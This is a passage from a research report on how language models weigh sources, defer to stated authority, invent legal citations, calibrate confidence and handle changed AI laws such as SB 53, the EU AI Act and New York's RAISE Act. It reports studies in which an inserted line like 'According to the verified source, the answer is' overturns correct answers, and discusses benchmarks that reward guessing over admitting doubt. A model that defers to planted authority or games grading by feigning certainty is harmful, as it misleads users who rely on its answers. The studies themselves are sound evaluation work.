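| Answer a question when only a bad source has the answer | Giving that answer instead of abstaining | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Choose between a good source and a bad one | Not giving the good source's answer | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Summarise a good source and a bad one | Including the bad source's fact | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

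The highest failure rates for summaries all involve Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman themselves class as potentially trustworthy, so some of those failures are debatable. The other failures are harder to excuse. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but still included the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program" in its summary of the agency.

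Models that reason at length before answering were much better at choosing between two sources, but their advantage shrank in summaries, where o3 did worse than GPT-4o in most pairings. The researchers noticed that a model would often identify a bad source early in its reasoning and later lose track of the warning.

All of these models are old by now. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found the same gap between recognising and using in several newer ones. In one of their tests, two observers disagree about an event, and the model sees how often each has been right before. In separate conversations, the researchers asked which observer had the better record and which account the model supported. Then they swapped the records. If one observer supports A and the other supports B, the effect of the swap is

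Pr(choose B | B's observer has the better record) − Pr(choose B | A's observer has the better record)

They also varied whether the reports came from independent observations or from a single one.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
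| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

Zhang and colleagues set no right answer for these cases, but a reader who must choose between two accounts, with nothing else to separate them, should always choose the one from the observer with the better record. That would give an effect of 100. GPT-6 Sol did this, while GPT-5.4 chose that account only slightly more often than the other, although both models could identify the better record every time. GPT-6 Sol barely responded to independence, perhaps because it had already chosen based on the records. Presentation affected some models more than the evidence did. Changing only the order of the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the records moved them by 1 point.

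The most encouraging result for legal questions is that 11 of the 13 models chose correctly at least 96 percent of the time when a trusted record settled the dispute. When nothing settled it, an explicit rule for weighing evidence also helped. In two 27-billion-parameter models, the rule raised the effect of the observers' records by 39 and 47 points compared with presenting the same evidence without it.

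### Preferences that models don't state

Which outlets a model says it trusts doesn't reliably predict which ones it will use. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They first asked each model to choose between named outlets, and later showed it articles with the same meaning under different outlets' names. The rankings from the two tests matched closely for some models and outlets and poorly for others.

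They then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with three articles on each event, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices partly followed the names instead of the articles. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. A model with this preference could pass over an accurate report on SB 53 because of where it appeared and choose a mistaken one from an outlet it favours.

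Instructions to consider something specific worked better. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose a seller on Amazon with price in mind, it picked the cheapest 70 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. The rating prompt in Learn2Discern and the weighing rule of Zhang and colleagues also told the model what to consider. An instruction such as "check the requirement against the statute" is therefore more promising than "don't be biased".

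### Sources with a stated record

A careful reader should ignore a source that does no better than chance, and treat a claim from a source that is usually wrong as evidence against that claim. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models do this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* They added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a friend or a dog in place of the professor, and had the models answer each question hundreds of times.

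Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. Its hint then has a likelihood ratio of

r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

The ratio is 1 at r = 25 percent, where the hint is worthless, and less than 1 when r is lower. But both models tested still moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt declared an accuracy of 25 percent, or even zero. As the declared accuracy rose from 5 to 95 percent, the ratio should have grown 361-fold, but the average shift in the models' answers implies that it grew about 4.3-fold in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5-fold in Gemma 4 E2B.

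Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds on the suggested answer by about 1.6, enough to raise a 25 percent chance to 34 percent. When the researchers put hints inside a mock search result and warned the models not to trust it, the effect weakened but didn't disappear. The models could use negative evidence when it was stated more plainly, since "the answer is not (X)" moved them away from X. So telling a small model that a campaign page is unreliable may protect it less than telling it "SB 53 does not require approval."

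The models had only 2 to 4 billion weights, and the largest systems may respond differently. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the more reassuring result that models followed a false claim more often when its source was described as more accurate. The two results are compatible because the small models also responded in the right direction, but far too weakly.

The same paper found that models were especially likely to follow a false claim when it was presented as the official result of a lookup tool. A person's credentials can have a similar effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to endorsements from people with more stated expertise, and became more confident in their errors when such people endorsed a wrong answer.

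In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added the sentence "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. This reversed 45 to 88 percent of previously correct answers in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted. Most of the models were influenced less by a user who claimed to be an expert. By altering the internal activity of three open models, the researchers could greatly reduce deference to sources while reducing deference to users much less. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore not teach it to defer less to search results.

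### Trust that varies with the subject

A campaign site can be accurate about its own aims but unreliable about statutes, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledged that having only one reliability score per site was a limitation. Models do adjust their trust in a source by subject to some extent. When Khan and colleagues had models recommend research papers, those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of comparisons on health and 19 percent on computer vision. The adjustment was weaker for news outlets, which cover many subjects.

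Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far models extend a source's record of accuracy to other kinds of claims. In an invented village, one forecaster has predicted the river's level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10 out of 20. Each then endorses an explanation of some local event, for example that a recurring summer fever comes from the goat pens, or from the spirits of a burial ground. Guan compared how likely the models rated an explanation when the better forecaster endorsed it and when the worse one did. In five of the six models, the better record added between 18 and 30 points for natural causes but at most 6 for spiritual ones. In the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, it made little difference for either.

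Ordinary Bayesian reasoning explains part of this gap, because an endorsement adds fewer points to a belief that starts near zero. To allow for that, Guan told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist, which made the spiritual explanations much more plausible from the start. The gap closed in one of the five models and remained in the other four. Those four seem to treat skill at forecasting a river as relevant to claims about fevers and goats but not to claims about spirits.

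That is the sort of limit a reader needs for a campaign site, but it may depend on how well a speaker seems to suit a subject. In another of Guan's experiments, most models found meaningless New Age sentences more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist, but favored the physicist when the sentences used physics terms instead. People found the physicist more credible on both versions. Models might likewise find a group with "law" in its name credible on legal claims before anyone has checked them. Nobody has tested this with legal subjects.

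### Where the findings agree and clash

The source hardly mattered in Learn2Discern but consistently changed answers in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. Their designs explain much of this difference. All the sources in Learn2Discern were news sites, so a model had to know something about each one, and it also had its own answer to weigh against the claim. Schuster and colleagues compared different kinds of source, whose names made the kind obvious, on subjects the model knew nothing about.

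The results conflict more clearly on whether greater general ability solves the problem. Reasoning models did better in part of the SMeL Test, but *Who Endorsed It?* found that they too deferred to experts who were wrong. GPT-6 Sol used the observers' records perfectly, whereas the earlier GPT-5.4 largely ignored them. In Learn2Discern, however, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on source discernment. A developer can't assume that the next model will weigh sources well just because it is more capable overall.

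The age of the models limits what we can conclude about today's chatbots. Learn2Discern covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini and smaller systems, and Schuster and colleagues used open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Their exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. The gap between recognising a reliable source and relying on it is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues found it in much more recent models. The repetition result most needs retesting, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to whether reports were independent.

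### A campaign page set against a statute

None of these experiments used a law and a page that misdescribes it. Their results still suggest where a model would go wrong with each part of the campaign paragraph:

| Part of the campaign page | What to compare it with | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 became law in March | The legislative record | Following several pages that repeat March over one record that gives September |
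| A state inspector must approve new models | The text of the law | Adding the inspector to a summary, because the law never mentions one |
| The unnamed head of safety's words | Nothing available | Repeating them, because no other page has anything on the subject |
| The argument for outside reviewers | Its own premises | Dropping it because the rest of the page is unreliable |

The inspector is probably the hardest case. A statute lists what companies must do but rarely what they don't have to do, so the two texts don't contradict each other the way two different dates would. The SMeL Test found far more errors when a bad source added a fact than when it disputed one. A model should therefore look for the section of the law that creates each requirement. If it finds none, it should leave out or flag the requirement, no matter how many pages mention it.

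A preference for government sources is useful for this task. The legislature's copy of SB 53 is the best evidence of what the law requires, and a model that ranks it above a newspaper, and a newspaper above a stranger's post, will usually get the law right. The model should apply this preference only to questions the document can settle. The text of SB 53 can't establish whether the law will prevent accidents, and a minister's summary of a bill is no substitute for the bill's text.

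The same preference does harm when an official document is wrong. One example is South Africa's draft AI policy, with its fictitious journals. Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that many models would give up a correct answer to agree with such a document. Schuster and colleagues warn that outside interests can capture institutions. The government agencies that models preferred in their experiment did not exist, so a campaign or trade association that calls itself a commission could gain the same advantage. A model should therefore confirm that a page comes from the body that made the law before giving it a statute's authority.

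## Tests of legal knowledge, invented citations and calibration

A model given the text of SB 53 can check a claim that the law creates a state inspector and find no such section. Without the text, it can catch the error only if it learned the law in training. If it didn't, its answer should at least show some doubt. Researchers have tested whether models know the law and whether they show doubt when they don't, mostly on court cases, where wrong answers are easy to prove.

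### How often models get the law wrong

In the best-known early test, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (*Large Legal Fictions*, 2024) asked several models about American federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that the models hallucinated, giving fluent but false answers, between 58 percent of the time (GPT-4) and 88 percent (Llama 2). A follow-up from Stanford examined commercial legal research tools, which search legal documents before they answer. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that they hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

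Those models are long out of date, and later ones invent far fewer cases, but the improvement hasn't been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked the roughly 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from about 25 percent in GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent in GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1. Newer models' tendency to cite less famous cases doesn't explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and invented the fewest. The true error rates are higher, since the count leaves out real cases that don't support the point they're cited for.

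Error rates also vary with the kind of legal source. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answer 21 essay questions under three kinds of prompt. A law graduate checked every law and precedent in the 189 answers. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9 percent were false, compared with 14.8 percent of the 2,575 mentions of laws. These figures include real sources that the models misquoted, so the share of precedents they invented is lower than 66.9 percent.

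The model o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions. It cited far more sources than the other two models and got about 30 percent of them wrong, yet legal academics gave its essays higher marks than GPT-4o's. Adding the relevant articles of law to the prompt lowered the rate of false mentions in all three models.

Current models have learned a lot of American case law. Demir gave ten small or inexpensive models only a case's citation and five possible holdings (a holding is a court's ruling on a point of law). Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the correct holding 74 percent of the time and GPT-6 Luna 53 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

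### Famous laws and little-known ones

How a model handles a lawyer's citations or a famous statute is a poor guide to how well it knows an obscure state bill. In the closest comparison, *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. Half of the questions concerned the European Union's GDPR, which is widely discussed online, and half concerned Saudi Arabia's newer and much less discussed law. The models had to answer from stored knowledge, and the instructions allowed them to reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

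| | GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right article | 94–100% | 7–40% |
| Named a wrong article | 0–6% | 60–77% |
| Declined to name one when none existed | 89% | 50% |

Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference, so the problem was probably that the models had read little about the Saudi law. Their wrong answers also looked plausible. On questions that had an answer, two fifths of the wrong citations to the Saudi law were within three articles of the right one. Limits on free accounts cut the study to 372 of 720 planned answers, only 55 of them from Gemini, but the gap in results between the laws is far too large for the missing answers to explain.

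The work of Kalai and colleagues on facts that appear only once in training helps explain the gap. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern reveals which article covers data breaches or on what day a bill left committee. If the training text didn't include such a fact, the model can only guess or decline to answer. To estimate how many facts are missing, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how likely the next fact is to be one the sample doesn't contain. For arbitrary facts, they prove that with at least 99 percent probability

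error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. In the earlier birthday example, s is 20 percent and m is 364. If N is 100 million and δ is zero, the lower limit is about 18 percent. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but if it does so more often than its training text does, δ grows.

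This proof applies only when the training text is true, but models also copy falsehoods. A little-known bill described mostly by its campaigners can lead a model both to guess wrongly and to repeat false claims. Suppose the bill's reporting deadline appears on one page in the training data, while thirty campaign pages falsely state that the bill creates an inspector. The model may have to guess the deadline, and if it is well calibrated, its confidence will be low. But it will probably repeat the inspector claim confidently because that claim appeared so often. Training the model to indicate when it is guessing would therefore help with the deadline but not with the inspector.

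### Benchmarks on AI legislation

At least four benchmarks cover AI legislation, all of them about the European Union's AI Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) presents the newest, which has 110 open-ended questions about the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, and describes three others. One of those uses 100 multiple-choice questions, another compares models' judgements of compliance with those of legal experts, and the third includes classifying systems by risk and finding the right article of the Act. There seems to be no benchmark on American state AI laws such as SB 53.

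Virgolin and colleagues listed up to five points that a correct answer to each question must contain, and had GPT-5.4 check the answers against the list. GPT-5.5 got every point right on 89.1 percent of questions with web search, and on 89.4 percent when it was given five excerpts from a document search instead. Five purpose-built assistants from companies and a university scored between 62.7 and 90.3 percent. A good general model that can look things up therefore answers most questions about a famous AI law completely. The main results don't show how well GPT-5.5 answers without looking anything up, and the researchers didn't measure calibration.

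One of the most common failures was listing "limited risk" among the Act's risk categories without adding that the Act doesn't define the term, which many summaries use. The grader failed 33 of 48 judgements on this point. The error is much less harmful than inventing an inspector, but it shows that systems that can look up the law can still repeat a popular description of it.

### Checking a citation against its source

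Advocacy often cites sources, and a model can check whether they exist and support the claim. To test this skill, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were models' statements of case holdings from a study by Dahl and colleagues, and only 42 were correct. The errors were of five kinds: nonexistent cases, names that don't match the case, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real cases that don't support the claim.

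A checker can fail by missing errors or by raising false alarms. Precision is the share of its flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of real errors it flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A checker that flagged everything would have perfect recall but poor precision, and so a poor F1.

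| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 with the researchers' search tools | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |

Claude Code had the best F1 but missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 with tools found most of them, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. The other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-27B, scored 40 percent or lower. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary documents, because fewer of them contain errors.

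Liu and colleagues call misrepresented content the hardest error to detect in their conclusion, but in their detailed results GPT-5 found 83.2 percent of misrepresentations, 95.2 percent of altered quotations and only 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often omit page numbers. Weaker models found only about half of the altered quotations and misrepresentations. Misrepresentation still matters most in policy writing, because a wrong page number rarely misleads anyone about what a law requires. Misrepresentation is also common. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which involved citing a real authority for something it doesn't support.

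Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the checkers searched. It lacked 132 of the correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent. A model that can't find an obscure bill could likewise reject an accurate campaign page about it.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full text of a court decision and one claim about it, so the models did not have to search for the decision. They wrote 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions supported some claims, contradicted others, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. The seven models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their accuracy ranged from 81 percent (Llama) to 97 percent (Gemini 3 Flash).

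On average, the models accepted as supported 4.3 percent of the claims the decision contradicted and 15.4 percent of the claims it did not address. The best model accepted 3.4 percent and 3.7 percent, respectively. Llama accepted 48.8 percent of the claims the decision did not address. SB 53 likewise does not address inspectors.

Some of these mistakes came from stored knowledge. One decision cited a traffic law only by number, while the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone. Many models marked the claim as supported because the description is legally accurate, even though it doesn't appear in the decision. That mistake seems forgivable, but a model that had learned about the inspector from campaign pages could fill in a gap in SB 53 the same way.

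Models also misreport duties more often than dates. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B extracted clauses from 510 commercial contracts. Among correctly detected clauses, the models made errors on 65 to 74 percent of those about amounts or duties, compared with 29 to 35 percent of those about dates. The grading was strict enough that leaving out one exception counted as an error. The study covers contracts, not statutes, but it suggests that a model summarising SB 53 is more likely to misstate what companies must do than when the law took effect.

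### Declining to answer

If no source supports a claim, a model should decline to name one. Demir used CaseHOLD to test whether models do this. Each CaseHOLD question contains a passage from a court opinion, and the model must choose the holding that the court gave for a cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every question also had the option "none of these".

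Six of the models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
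| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 60.8% | 9.5% |

Jev picked the fewest wrong answers but rejected a quarter of the questions that had an answer. The ordinary models ran with little or no reasoning, and none was a leading company's flagship, so the best current systems may do better.

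When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the share of wrong citations across all questions fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent. But the share of questions that a person would have to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong citation would do. For example, a company that delays a launch to wait for an inspector who does not exist loses far more than the few minutes it takes to look up the law.

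Kalai and colleagues argue that models tend to guess rather than decline to answer because the tests developers use reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits doubt. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

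Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 percent a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure of its answer would expect to lose a point by giving it (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3.

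The AI Act benchmark shows how grading can penalize caution. The two questions that systems failed most often asked whether certain uses of AI are high-risk. The grader required a clear no and rejected "not necessarily", which accounts for nearly all the failures. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. Training a model to score well on those questions would teach it to sound more certain.

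Stating a penalty may not be enough, however. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that when researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers to general questions, the models' stated confidence stayed about as informative as before, but the models didn't use it to decide when to decline. Software outside the model could apply the threshold, provided the stated confidence is informative. More training in reasoning may not solve the problem either. Lou and Shin cite earlier work in which such training made models' abstention 24 percent worse on average.

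### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration with two scores. Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. The Brier score compares the confidence cᵢ in each answer with the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

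Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Here are three hypothetical models that each answer 300 questions about AI laws and get 210 right. Model A has the results used earlier to explain calibration.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 70% and 50% on 100 answers each, with 70 right in each group | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| B | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
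| C | 90% on 200 answers (180 right), 30% on 100 answers (30 right) | 0 | 0.13 |

B and C both have a perfect ECE, but only C helps a user decide which answers to check, which is why it has a better Brier score. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a measure of overconfidence, average confidence minus overall accuracy. Model A scores zero on this measure because its overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

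Few researchers have measured calibration on legal questions. Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence on 1,000 CaseHOLD items, some with the correct holding removed. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. When GPT-6 Luna picked a holding on an item with no correct option, its average confidence was 91 percent.

Alrajeh also found an average stated confidence of 91 percent for false citations, here to data protection laws, while correct answers averaged 95 percent. Alrajeh concluded that no cut-off could separate the two without also rejecting most of the correct answers. Demir had more success with a cut-off. Treating every answer below 90 percent confidence as "none" reduced GPT-6 Luna's wrong picks about as much as a check by a decision model did. However, Demir's models had a passage to read, while Alrajeh's had to recall an article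 number. In both studies, a stated confidence of 90 percent didn't mean a 90 percent chance of being right, and finding a useful cut-off requires questions with known answers.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with a confidence score of 9 or more. This share was 31.7 percent for Meta AI, 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. The measure mixes accuracy with calibration, since a model that is rarely wrong will have a low share whatever confidence it states. The paper doesn't present the measure as a formal estimate of calibration.

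Tests outside law suggest that models' stated confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar subjects. *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions from many cultures, found that most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they stated more than 90 percent confidence on unfamiliar questions. An obscure state bill is probably unfamiliar to models in the same way.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of fifteen models, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing on four-option questions and stating 25 percent confidence every time. No one seems to have published calibration scores for questions about AI legislation.

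### Accepting a user's mistaken premise

People who have read a campaign page may bring its errors into their questions. Someone who believes the inspector exists might ask a chatbot how many weeks before a launch to apply for approval, and an answer about timing would confirm the error. Lou and Shin think models will probably build on users' mistaken legal premises, but they don't measure how often.

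Alrajeh tested a simple version with questions such as whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs breach notification. That article covers a person's right to move their data. The three models accepted the false premise in 10 of 52 answers and correctly rejected it in 33. These yes-or-no questions invited the models to check the premise, so the question about timing would probably be harder.

Models seem better at resisting false claims about the law when they know the law in question. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions with a false premise about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92 percent of them, while most of the other models were more easily misled. Models with a weak grasp of the subject tended to accept the false premises, and worked examples made some of them more likely to do so. A model that resists false claims about the GDPR could therefore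 still accept one about a state bill it barely knows.

A premise can also be a real rule that doesn't apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. That is the limit in other civil cases, but it is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A model that answered yes and cited the 30-day rule would pass any check that the rule exists, but the user might give up an appeal that was still possible. Taranukhin and Shwartz want tests to reward answers that correct the premise, state when a rule applies, or ask for a missing fact. For the question about the inspector, such an answer would explain that SB 53 requires no approval and then describe what the company must publish and report.

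Models shouldn't reject every premise, because some are true. When Alrajeh's questions paired an article with its real subject, the models confirmed the match only 57.7 percent of the time. A test about AI laws would also need questions with true premises, such as the premise that SB 53 requires certain developers to report some safety incidents.

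## Tests of models on laws that have changed

A user's mistaken premise can come from a page that was correct when it was written. Until July 2026, the European Union's AI Act was due to apply its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

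### The AI Act's old and new deadlines

The amendment moved only some of the Act's deadlines. The bans on certain uses of AI and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. An industry group that writes "the EU has delayed the AI Act" therefore misdescribes the law, as does a campaigner who writes that the high-risk rules already apply. The right answer depends on the date in the question:

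| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| On 1 July 2026, when were the stand-alone high-risk rules due to apply? | 2 August 2026 |
| When do they apply under the law as of December 2026? | 2 December 2027 |
| Did a company have to follow them in September 2026? | No |
| Did any duties under the Act begin on 2 August 2026? | Yes, most of the transparency duties |
| Was a page from March 2026 wrong to give 2 August 2026? | No, but it is now outdated |

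Writers had two years to repeat the old date. Suppose a training corpus contains 9,000 pages with the old date and 1,000 with the new one (invented numbers). The models of Churina and colleagues came fairly close to reproducing the mix they trained on, so a similar model would give the new date only about one time in ten. Filtering for accuracy or reputation would not help, because the 9,000 pages were accurate when written and many came from careful writers. If a model's training data end before July 2026, they may contain only the old date.

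Newer pages can mislead too. The first recital of the amending regulation states that all the Act's rules will apply by 2 August 2027, because it describes the Act before the change. A search tool that returned only that passage would give a model an outdated answer. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, another law firm's page, describes the rules as starting once technical standards are ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, reports that the adopted text has fixed dates instead. A company that relied on the CMS page might prepare for an early start that the adopted text doesn't allow.

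Leaseurope makes a different mistake. It gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for both stand-alone systems and systems built into products, but the product rules were due on 2 August 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, makes the same mistake, although FPF's own chart, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), shows the product date moving from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is one of the more dependable pages. It reprints the official text and gives the correct date of entry into force.

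Tests also go out of date. The benchmark by Virgolin and colleagues covers the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, so a model that gives the current high-risk deadline would now be marked wrong on any unrevised question about it.

### Two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, kept the same name when its contents changed. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and insisted on changes. She signed the June bill on 19 December in return for a promise that a second bill would amend it.

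The title of that second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), mentions only that it will "repeal certain provisions". The bill's text repeals all of article 44-B, where the June bill had put the RAISE Act, and adds a new article with the same number. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

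The amendment covers fewer developers, lowers the penalties and delays enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site, gives the new maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The official New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* adds that the bill sets up an office to oversee developers. An accurate description of one version can therefore be false of the other:

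| Statement | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The RAISE Act is article 44-B of the general business law | True | True |
| No fine can exceed $3 million | False | True |
| A new state office oversees developers | False | True |
| The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | False | True |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the new text comes from California's SB 53. A model that confused the two states' laws could now give a better answer about New York's law than one that remembered the June bill perfectly.

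Between the two signatures, some descriptions of the law treated planned revisions as already enacted. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* said in December that Hochul had signed "a revised version", but Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* pointed out that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. A page like Fisher Phillips' was wrong for three months, until the second signature made it roughly right.

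### Superseded law and new law applied to old facts

When a law has changed, a model can mistakenly apply the old rule, or it can apply the current rule to events that the old one still governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested for both mistakes in German law. A language model drafted 697 questions from six federal statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them.

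Of these, 115 depend on amendments made after November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but now an email is enough. The other 197 questions concern older events. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That became lawful in August 2017, so a model that applies today's law will get the case wrong. For 84 of the 197, a model has to combine several provisions.

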